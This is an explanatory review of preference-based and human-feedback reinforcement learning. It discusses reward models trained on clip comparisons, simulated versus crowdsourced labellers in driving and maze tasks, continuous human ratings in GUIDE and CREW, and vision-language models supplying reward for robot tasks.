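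Training maximizes the probability of people's actual choices by minimizing −log of the probability the model assigns to each one. With sums of 3 and 2, this loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so its loss is the average, 0.81. This tie loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the two sums are equal, so training on ties pushes the sums closer together.

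The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 1 to the score of every step raises both sums in a pair of 50-step clips by 50 and leaves the probability unchanged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the choices therefore cannot be used to tell a reward of −1 per step from one of +1. This matters a great deal when the agent can end an episode early. In grid worlds of this kind, they found that agents performed catastrophically badly without a fix.

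### One label for a hundred steps

The person chooses after both clips have ended and compares them as wholes. If each clip has 50 steps, the learning algorithm has to divide one label among 100 steps. Delayed task rewards create the same credit assignment problem on a larger scale.

The formula spreads each label evenly over the steps in a clip. If the sums are 3 and 2 and the person picks the first clip, the update pushes the score of every step in that clip up with a strength of 0.27 (1 − 0.73) and every score in the other clip down equally. Even if a near miss decided the comparison, the update pushes its score down no harder than those of the 49 uneventful steps around it. The model can learn to tell them apart only over many pairs. Ordinary cruising appears in both winning and losing clips, so the pushes roughly cancel, whereas near misses appear mostly in losing clips, so their scores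 keep falling.

In *Uni-RLHF*, a collection of tasks with crowdsourced labels, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared a simple network with a more flexible model that also learns how much each step should count. They report that the flexible model did better, particularly in tasks with sparse reward. Its average scores were higher in both kinds of task, but it gained less in the sparse tasks (about 4 points on a scale where 100 is expert performance) than in the dense ones (about 7 points).

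Labellers can also mark important moments directly. In two mazes with sparse reward, they marked moments such as turns, and a network learned to predict the nearest one from the agent's current state. Agents given this prediction as a subgoal scored 132 in the smaller maze and 151 in the larger one, compared with 60 and 97 without it. Each setup was run three times and the results varied widely, so only the gain in the smaller maze is reasonably clear.

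### Driver and SMARTS

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used an early driving test called Driver, a small simulation in which a car shares a short stretch of road with another car. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the car's position in its lane, its speed and its distance from the other car. The algorithm learns only the weights, and it chooses the pairs of clips that should narrow them down fastest. The reward is dense because the features change from step to step. Learning a few weights is also much easier than learning a score for every possible situation.

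Yuan and colleagues used three scenarios from SMARTS, a larger simulator with more traffic. In *cruise*, the car has to reach the end of a particular lane on a straight three-lane road. In *cut-in*, other cars on the same kind of road swerve in front of the car or brake suddenly. In *left turn*, the car has to turn at a junction and merge into a particular lane. The agent acts ten times a second.

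The task reward has eight parts. The car earns 1 point per metre towards the goal, 20 for arriving, a smaller bonus for ending near the goal and 0.3 for each step in the correct lane. It loses 0.3 per step, 1 for each lane change, 6 for leaving the road or lane or driving the wrong way, and 40 for a collision. The lane reward cancels the per-step penalty, so a car parked in the correct lane earns nothing. A car that crashes after driving 50 metres in that lane earns 10, so some crashes score higher than staying parked, as they do under MetaDrive's reward.

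For each scenario, the researchers recorded 800 drives by an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and 200 by one that succeeded at least 95% of the time. Labellers then compared 2,000 pairs of five-second clips. They belonged to a team of about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. On the straight roads, they followed these rules in order of priority:

1. A car that reaches the endpoint beats one that doesn't, and a car that collides or leaves the road loses to one that doesn't.
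2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, the faster car wins.
3. A car that stays in the target lane beats one that doesn't.
4. If the cars barely differ in speed or in their time in the target lane, the worker may call a tie.

In the left turn, speed came directly after the first rule. These rules pass the ranking check that MetaDrive's reward failed.

To reduce errors, experts provided five worked examples for each task. The researchers also included pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded workers' labels when their accuracy on these pairs fell below a threshold. In a check on the left-turn task, each measure improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. The labelling rules left little to personal taste, so this figure measures how well workers applied them.

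A sum of step scores cannot easily represent a strict order of priority. The simpler reward model in the study limits each score to between −1 and 1. Suppose a fast car scores 0.5 at each of 49 steps and then crashes, while a slower car scores 0.4 at all 50 steps. Even if the crash scores −1, the fast car's total is 3.5 points higher. To rank it below the slower car, the model has to also lower the scores of the steps before the crash. These lower scores could help the agent by warning it before the impact.

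### How the crowd's labels compared

Yuan and colleagues trained agents on the recorded drives alone, using rewards from three sources: the task reward, a reward model trained on scripted labels (a program picked the clip with more task reward), and a reward model trained on the workers' labels. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three runs that typically varied by about three points.

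| Scenario | Task reward | Scripted labels | Workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cut-in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

On average, agents trained on the workers' labels appear to do as well as agents trained on the task reward, but only because of the left turn. They did clearly worse in cruise and slightly worse in cut-in. In one recorded left turn, the agent trained on the task reward hit a car waiting at the junction, while the agent trained on the workers' labels stopped behind it. The task reward may encourage such crashes, since it gives a point for every metre forward and nothing for waiting.

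The researchers also describe the agents trained on workers' labels as more conservative. These agents drove about 1 metre per second slower in the cruise scenario but slightly faster in the other two.

In the left turn, human labels led scripted labels by 70% to 52%, but this is limited evidence that human judgement is better. The program that produced the scripted labels compared sums of task reward, while the workers put arrival and collisions first. A program could have applied the workers' rules just as well, but the study did not test one.

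It is also unclear how much any of the rewards contributed. Given the success rates of the two recorded agents, between about 51% and 84% of the recorded drives must have succeeded, and nearly all the trained agents had success rates within that range. An agent that only imitated the recordings would have been a useful baseline.

### Scripted teachers that err, skip and forget

Most research on preferences uses a program as the labeller. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around such programs, which they call simulated teachers. Their general formula is

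$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\left[\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{1} - \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^{2}\right]\right)}$$

where r is the true task reward, H is the number of steps in a clip and β sets how consistent the teacher is. A γ below 1 gives less weight to steps early in the clip.

| Teacher | Rule | If neither clip contains a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher sum | arbitrary choice |
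| Stoc | picks with the probability above, β = 1 | coin toss |
| Mistake | reverses 10% of Oracle's choices | arbitrary choice |
| Skip | discards the pair if both sums are below a threshold | no label |
| Equal | calls a tie if the sums are close | normally a tie |
| Myopic | Oracle with γ = 0.9 | arbitrary choice |

Myopic imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best. With 50-step clips, it puts just over half of the total weight on the last seven steps, and the step ten places before the last counts about a third as much as the last.

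The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and a PPO-based version of an earlier method, running each setting ten times. PEBBLE performed better in most tasks. Both algorithms often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that give wrong labels. In the harder walking task, Equal and Skip produced better agents than Oracle, so allowing a tie between two similar clips seems more useful than forcing a choice.

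Of the methods compared for choosing pairs to label, the best picked pairs that the reward model was uncertain about. With Equal as the teacher, these methods received more ties than the others and still produced better agents.

### When nine pairs in ten are ties

All four *B-Pref* tasks have dense reward. Lee and colleagues left sparse reward for later work because it adds problems such as exploration.

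Suppose the task rewards only arrival, and 5% of clips contain an arrival. If the program draws 2,000 pairs at random, about 1,805 of them (0.95² ≈ 90%) contain no arrival, 190 contain an arrival in exactly one clip, and 5 contain one in both. The teacher has a reason to prefer one clip over the other in only the 190 pairs, and in each of them the label shows only that arriving is better than not arriving. At the start of training, when the agent never arrives, no pair gives the teacher a reason to prefer either clip.

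Longer clips would reduce the number of ties. If arrivals are spread evenly and independently over the recordings, about 40% of clips ten times as long would contain one, and only 36% of pairs would have none in either clip. But credit assignment would be harder, because the algorithm would have to divide each label among ten times as many steps.

Sparse reward also changes what some of the teachers test. Given one clip with an arrival and one without, Stoc prefers the clip with the arrival only 73% of the time if arriving earns 1 point, but almost always if it earns 20, although the task is the same. Myopic behaves like Oracle in every pair with a single arrival, because even a heavily discounted reward is more than zero. Researchers could therefore conclude from a sparse-reward experiment that short-sighted labellers do no harm, even though discounting could rarely have changed Myopic's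 preference.

Equal can fail too. *RIME* (2024), a study of noisy preferences, describes how the threshold for a tie adapts to the agent:

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\times 0.1$$

T is the length of an episode and R_avg is the current policy's average return, so δ is a tenth of the agent's average reward per clip. The teacher calls a tie when the two clips' reward sums differ by less than δ. If the agent has never succeeded, δ is zero, so the teacher has to pick a winner even when both sums are zero. With a step penalty like the one in Maze, where a failed run totals −10, δ becomes negative and the teacher can never call a tie. A fixed positive threshold would avoid both problems.

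Scripting the teacher from dense reward avoids all of this, but the program can pick the better clip even when the agent is still acting at random and a person would see no difference. The number of labels an algorithm needs in such a test is therefore realistic only if people can also recognize progress from the beginning. The labels also pass on a reward that the designers already had, much as the trained driving experts' takeovers did.

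The ranking of algorithms might also change. PEBBLE first explores many different states without using any reward, because clips of random behaviour give a labeller little to compare. With a sparse reward and a person as the labeller, this exploration might matter more than how efficiently the algorithm uses its labels.

### What a person can see in two failed clips

Knox and colleagues describe a grid where every step gives a reward of −1. In one two-step clip the agent moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the collision.

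They propose that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where V* is the return that a perfect agent would get from a state onwards. Suppose both grid clips start five steps from the goal, so V* is −5. After two steps towards the goal V* is −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is −7, and the regret is 4. Putting these regrets into the preference formula gives a 98% chance that a person picks the first clip, compared with 50% for the sums of reward.

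Knox and colleagues tested this on 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers, who compared clips of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The van earned 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the resulting agents behaved more as people wanted. However, the workers were unusually well prepared, because the researchers had taught them the rewards as dollar amounts, let them drive the van and excluded anyone who misunderstood the task.

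A benchmark could script a teacher that uses regret to break ties between clips when reward is sparse. But regret depends on the optimal value function, V*, and computing V* means solving the task first, which is much harder for driving in traffic than for a small grid world.

The *Uni-RLHF* results provide indirect evidence on whether human tie-breaking helps. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns 1 point only at the goal. Workers were told to prefer the robot closer to the goal when neither was walking properly, which gave their labels information that the task reward lacks. Yet with the learning algorithm used in SMARTS and the simple reward model, agents scored 56 with workers' labels and 59 with scripted ones. Of two other algorithms, one did better with workers' labels and the other with scripted ones. The agents learned from recordings that included successes,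 so they did not have to find the goal themselves, which may have hidden any benefit from tie-breaking.

The Atari games in the same study give conflicting evidence. In Breakout, where the player earns points only when the ball breaks a brick, agents averaged 33.5 points with workers' labels and 3 with scripted ones. Many of the 40-step clips may have contained no broken brick, which would explain the gap. But points are also rare in Pong, where a player scores once per rally, and agents trained on the two kinds of label did equally well there.

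### Other tests with real labellers

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple compared scripted labels with crowdsourced ones in three simulated tasks where a body has to stand, walk or run. The scripted labels were a good substitute for the crowdsourced ones only in some circumstances. The two kinds of label could also produce similarly good agents without agreeing closely, so the rate of agreement is not a reliable measure of how useful labels are.

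Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, reduced the number of labels by starting from a rough reward that an engineer can write down. The reward model learns only a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a)$$

Here r⁰ is the rough reward and r′ is the correction, which lies between −1 and 1. In the test with people, a simulated robot arm had to open a window, and r⁰ was minus the distance from the hand to the window. Five volunteers provided the labels, with a budget of 400 comparisons during the first 200,000 training steps. The agent learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with PEBBLE, which had no rough reward.

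The interface makes this weaker evidence about human judgement. It showed each clip's total task reward above the animation, as a soft reference. That reward is dense, so a volunteer who picked the higher number would have given the same answers as a scripted Oracle. The researchers also asked the volunteers to avoid ties, which pushed them to choose even when they could see no difference. In a further test on a physical robot arm, a program produced all the labels.

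Their experiments with scripted teachers are more informative about sparse reward. Agents trained only on a rough reward succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the learned correction, they reached 100%, even when the rough reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The scripted teachers based their preferences on a dense reward, so the preferences gave the agents information that the sparse reward lacked.

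The method was also more robust to wrong labels. In a task where the arm has to press a button, an existing preference method succeeded 16% of the time when the teacher reversed 10% of its choices, and 2% when it reversed 15%. With a correction to a distance-based reward, the success rates were 99% and 46%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) note that most earlier studies simulated errors that were independent of what the clips show. They propose errors that depend on the clips' content, for example on how similar the two clips are.

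Cao and colleagues illustrate their method with a car that has to avoid obstacles. Its rough reward is sparse, with −1 near an obstacle, 10 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. Preferences would add what is hard to write down, such as a safe speed. Combining the two seems well suited to driving, but it could have the same problem as the pulse reward in the AirSim maze. A correction of 0.2 per step adds up to 10 points in 50 steps, as much as the goal is worth, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot rule out such a constant bonus.

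The 2026 brain-signal study in CARLA did combine preferences between driving clips with a task reward, but that reward was already dense.

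## Find Treasure and hide-and-seek: ten minutes of continuous human feedback

Live ratings can guide an agent while it acts, unlike comparisons of recordings. In GUIDE, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, a person watches an agent search a maze and rates it continuously for ten minutes. A network trained on these ratings then provides ratings in the person's place. Fifty people took part, whereas most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers.

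### The CREW platform and its three tasks

GUIDE runs on CREW, an open-source platform for experiments in which people work with learning agents. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) designed CREW to make larger studies practical. Participants can join separate sessions at the same time over a network, so the researchers could test 50 people within a week. People can give feedback by pressing buttons, rating the agent continuously or taking control of it, and CREW can record their eye movements, EEG and heart signals while they do.

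| | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | knock down pins | reach a treasure in a maze | catch a fleeing hider in a maze |
| Action | where to release the ball, when and which way it curves | the next place to go | the next place to go |
| Reward | number of pins after each roll | −1 per step, +10 at the treasure | −1 per step, +10 for the catch |
| Episode | 10 rolls | at most 15 seconds | at most 15 seconds |

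In the mazes, the agent sees a map from above, with unexplored areas covered in shadow. It chooses a destination and a route planner takes it there, so it doesn't have to learn to walk around walls. Because the start and treasure locations change between episodes, the agent has to learn how to search and can't just memorize a route.

*Pref-GUIDE*, the 2025 follow-up, counts ten ratings in five seconds. At that rate, a full episode has about 30 steps, and every failed search scores about −30. Bowling is much easier to learn, because three numbers determine a whole roll and the reward comes as soon as the pins fall.

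### From a mouse position to a reward

GUIDE turns the ratings into a reward as follows:

1. The person hovers the mouse over a window, and its position gives a rating between −1 and 1 at every step.
2. The program shifts each rating back by a fixed delay, which is two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes. The researchers chose these values by trying the tasks themselves.
3. The program adds the rating to the task reward. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as a position on a map, then learns from the sum.
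4. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the person's rating from the images and the agent's action. After ten minutes, its predictions replace the person for another ten.

Suppose the agent finds the treasure in six steps but makes one wrong turn on the way. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Task reward | Rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enters an unexplored corridor | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
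| 2 | continues along it | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | turns back towards explored ground | −1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| 4 | turns around again | −1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 5 | sees the treasure and heads for it | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 6 | reaches the treasure | 9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

The task reward is the same for the first five steps, so the agent would need many more episodes to learn from that reward alone that the third step was a mistake. With the ratings, that wrong turn immediately scores 1.3 points less than the step before it.

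The ratings matter even more when the search fails. An agent that takes 30 steps without finding the treasure scores −30, whether it explored most of the maze or stood still. If the person's ratings average 0.5 for the thorough search and −0.5 for standing still, the totals become −15 and −45. The agent can then learn to search better before it ever finds the treasure.

### What the ratings achieved

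Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG and SAC, which learned from the task reward alone, and with a version of Deep TAMER they had adapted to continuous actions. In the mazes, they also used a hand-built dense reward as a reference. It gave reward for exploration while the target was out of sight and for closeness to the target once it was visible.

In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. The task reward alone seems to be enough. Each test was only one game of ten rolls, so the scores are noisy. In the CREW benchmark, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that Deep TAMER agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests beat the standard algorithms at Bowling by about ten points.

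In Find Treasure and hide-and-seek, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and it reached the level of the standard algorithms in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Agents trained by the 15 people with the highest test scores performed almost as well as those trained on the hand-built dense reward.

The researchers tested each maze agent on 100 episodes, and averaging over 50 agents reduces the chance error to about 1.4 points. The lead over Deep TAMER is therefore real, but its cause is less clear because Deep TAMER's trainers pressed buttons, and its agents ignored the task reward and did not add up future ratings. Testing agents that combined button presses with the task reward would have shown how much the continuous ratings contributed.

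Some of the gain came from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG agents, but by the end of training the two explored at similar rates. Any lead the GUIDE agents still had then must have come from something else, such as going straight to the treasure once it was visible.

### Who trains agents well

Before training their agents, participants took six short tests. They had to align a ball with a target by eye, click when the screen changed colour, predict where a moving ball would go, recognize rotated shapes, fit shapes together, and identify a maze from a video of someone walking through it.

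People with higher overall test scores trained better agents (p = 0.001). The paper prints a correlation coefficient above 1, which is impossible, but with 50 people this p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Test scores would then account for about a fifth of the variation in agent performance. The two tests with shapes were the best predictors of that performance.

Both GUIDE and the CREW benchmark found a link between reflexes and success in hide-and-seek. The researchers suggest that in a fast game, people who react faster give feedback that matches the right moves. Six tests and three tasks make 18 possible links, and about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The reflex link is more credible than the others because it appears in both studies.

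These results don't show that spatial ability makes someone a good trainer. In the CREW benchmark, participants took the tests just before they trained the agents, so someone who was tired or bored would probably have done badly at both. A study that measured attention separately, or tested people on another day, could separate the effect of spatial ability from that of tiredness or boredom.

### One delay for everyone

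Zhang and colleagues argue that continuous ratings make a constant delay a reasonable assumption. Arakawa and colleagues had argued the opposite in their 2018 study of Maze and Taxi, expecting delay to depend on concentration and the complexity of the situation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. GUIDE's delays of one and two seconds are longer, perhaps because people need time to form a graded judgement or wait to see what happens.

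In the six-step example, one second is two steps. If a person takes a second and a half to respond, the program assigns each rating to the step after the one it was meant for. The wrong turn then gets the praise for step 2 and scores −0.4, while the correction gets the criticism and scores −1.7. If the person takes only half a second, each rating goes to the step before the one it was meant for, and step 2 gets the criticism.

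Continuous ratings limit this damage. The rating stays the same until the person moves the mouse, so a one-step timing error matters only when the rating changes. If the person moves the mouse every few seconds, most steps would get the correct rating even with the wrong delay, but the errors would occur just when the agent's behaviour had improved or worsened.

The researchers could have fitted a delay to each participant, for example by trying several values and keeping the one that made the ratings easiest to predict. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another method, which pauses the agent at every step until the person responds. Pausing would remove the uncertainty but rule out a fast game such as hide-and-seek.

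### How the ratings change the best route

The ratings are not potential-based shaping, so they can change which policy is best. For example, suppose the agent can reach a treasure by a five-step route or a ten-step route. Without ratings or discounting, the short route scores 5 and the long one 0. If the person rates every step of the short route −1 and every step of the long route +1, the short route scores 0 and the long one 10.

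Few people would rate a quick success so badly. A more likely problem is that praise reduces the agent's incentive to hurry. An extra step normally loses the agent one point, but only 0.2 if the person rates exploration at 0.8. This would not affect the success rate as long as the agent still reached the treasure within 15 seconds.

The step penalty keeps the agent from collecting praise forever. Since no rating exceeds 1, even constant praise only cancels the penalty, and the agent still gains 10 points by reaching the treasure. A penalty of only 0.01 per step, as in the grid-world Maze, would not prevent the agent from collecting praise indefinitely.

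DQN-TAMER limits such side effects by gradually reducing the person's influence. GUIDE does not, because the imitating network keeps supplying ratings after the person leaves.

### Imitating a person who changes their mind

The network learns to predict ratings with as little error as possible, so it averages out random mistakes but reproduces consistent ones. If a person always praises exploration, even when the treasure is already visible, the network learns to rate exploration highly in that situation too.

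Another problem arises when the rater's standards change. Suppose someone rates aimless exploration at 0.8 in the first five minutes, when any movement is progress, but at −0.2 later. The network would predict roughly the average, 0.3, which is too lenient for an agent that has already learned to explore.

Zhang and colleagues inspected the network's predictions on new runs, and the predictions looked sensible. This does not show how much they helped the agent, because it also kept receiving the task reward in the second ten minutes. Comparing it with a second agent that continued with the task reward alone would have shown how much the predictions added.

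*Pref-GUIDE* supports the suspicion that people's standards change. It compared pairs of nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart and found that the same person had often rated them very differently. Random inattention could also produce such differences. The 2021 survey reports a more specific trend, with people giving less positive feedback over time.

The follow-up used the ratings and saved agents of the 50 GUIDE participants and changed only the network that replaces the person. Within each five-second window of ten ratings, the program compares every pair of moments and marks the higher-rated one as preferred. This yields 45 comparisons but no new information. Differences of less than 5% of the scale count as ties. A network then learns a reward from these comparisons, using the same formula as for pairs of driving clips.

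This removes the effect of slow changes in a person's standards, but it also discards useful information. If someone rates five seconds of good searching at about 0.8 and, a minute later, five seconds of standing still at about −0.8, the two are never compared. The network can infer that searching is better only from windows that contain both.

The agents then trained without a person for another 50 minutes in the mazes and 15 minutes in Bowling. The new network beat GUIDE's in all three tasks with the 15 highest-scoring participants, but did slightly worse in Find Treasure with all 50. Comparisons over short windows evidently help only if the original ratings are good enough.

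### Fifty people instead of one

A second version of *Pref-GUIDE* pools the participants' feedback by training one network per person and having all 50 networks vote on each pair of moments. The final reward network learns from the share of votes, so a narrow majority counts for less than a unanimous vote. This version performed best in every task, and in both mazes it beat the hand-built dense reward, which was supposed to be the upper bound.

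The dense reward was therefore good, but not the best possible. But the comparison with GUIDE now involves more than eight hours of human time, because fifty people each gave ratings for ten minutes. An engineer could do a lot of work on a hand-built reward in that time, although the pooled network can be reused for any number of new agents in the same task.

Training one network on everyone's comparisons worked better in Bowling but worse in the mazes, where people apparently disagreed more about what the agent should do.

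The votes also raise some doubt that people with low test scores are poor judges. In Find Treasure, the 15 people with the lowest scores made up 30% of the group and cast 29.8% of the winning votes, while the top 15 cast 29.9%. If the low scorers' networks had made much worse judgements, they should have been on the losing side more often. The low scorers may have differed from the top group in how clearly or promptly they responded. Most pairs may also have been easy enough that even a poor network voted with the majority.

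### Asking only when learning stalls

Another way to save human time is for the agent to ask for help only when it needs it. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) introduced a method for this called SPARQ. The agent asks when its performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can ask a limited number of questions and has to wait for a while after each one. The helper's answer replaces the agent's next action.

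They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube. A program played the part of the human.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Questions per success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 1.33 | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 | 12.6% |
| When learning stalls | 100% | 0.66 | 13.2% |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as an agent that asked at every step, but asking at random did just as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The agent observes the position of the cube and chooses a position for the hand, so the right action is essentially to repeat the observation. The agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, which suggests that an attempt lasted little more than one step, with hardly any delay over which to assign credit.

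The reward was not truly sparse either, because the arm earned a shaping reward based on its distance from the cube as well as 1 point for grasping it. SPARQ may depend on such a dense signal. In Find Treasure, an agent that has never succeeded scores −30 in every episode, so its learning always appears to have stalled. It would ask as often as the waiting period allowed until it ran out of questions, much like an agent that asks at fixed intervals. To do better, it would need a measure of progress that the task reward doesn't provide.

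CREW also includes simulated humans but recommends them only for finding bugs, because they rely on knowledge that nobody would have about a new task. SPARQ's results come from a single simulated task. A test with people would also have to measure how well they answer when a question interrupts what they are doing.

### Replacing the observer with a vision-language model

Two studies from 2026 use no human feedback. They rely instead on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text.

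*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SurgPhaseBench, a set of 12 simulated surgical tasks such as picking up a needle. The task reward depends only on final success, not on partial progress such as lifting the needle. People list the phases of each task, such as approach, grasp, lift and success. A vision-language model then takes seven images from a recorded attempt and outputs the furthest phase reached, when the robot first reached it, and its confidence in that answer.

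A program converts the report into extra reward. For reaching the lift phase, it spreads a total of 0.55 points over the steps within ten steps of the reported time. The robot learns from these recordings and from its own new attempts, which still receive only the sparse reward. It also imitates the useful parts of the recordings.

In the five training tasks, this method succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 12% for the sparse reward alone. The success rate was 89% when the simulator supplied the correct phases in place of the model's output. The model identified the exact phase in only 33% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task, though it was usually within one phase. Its time estimates were off by 8 to 25 steps on average, so in some tasks much of the extra reward must have gone to the wrong steps.

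Timing still mattered. In a test with a real robot arm that had to pick up a block, the method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. When the researchers spread the same credit evenly over the whole attempt, the robot succeeded in only 6. A single label for a hundred steps doesn't show which steps helped, and the model reduces this problem by indicating when the progress happened.

The recordings weaken the claim to learn from sparse reward. In the main experiment, they came from an agent trained on a dense reward from the simulator. In a separate comparison, success averaged 85% with such recordings, 73% with recordings from an agent trained on the sparse reward, and 34% with recordings of random behaviour. The model can identify progress in a failed attempt, but a person or agent must first make that progress.

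*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses a model to divide a written instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions as code. RDA trains an agent on each one, examines videos of the results, and revises the best reward function to fix what went wrong. It repeats this for five rounds.

The study directly compares sparse and dense rewards in the same tasks, which is rare. In 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, agents succeeded 17% of the time when trained on the sparse reward and 74% of the time when trained on hand-built dense rewards. Eureka, an earlier method that writes reward code but revises it using only numerical results, reached 87%, and RDA reached 90%.

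RDA's advantage over Eureka was clearer in how the agents behaved. In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target. Agents trained with Eureka's reward threw it, which still counted as a success. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka scored 0.47, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than RDA's 42%. Another language model gave the instruction-following scores, so people might not agree with them.

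RDA saves human time by using far more computation. In the tabletop tasks, it tests four reward functions in each of five rounds, so it needs 20 training runs where a hand-built reward needs one. In a smaller test, success rose from 20% with one reward function per round to 100% with eight. Some of RDA's lead over hand-built rewards may therefore come from trying many rewards and keeping the best, which a human designer could also do with the same amount of computation.
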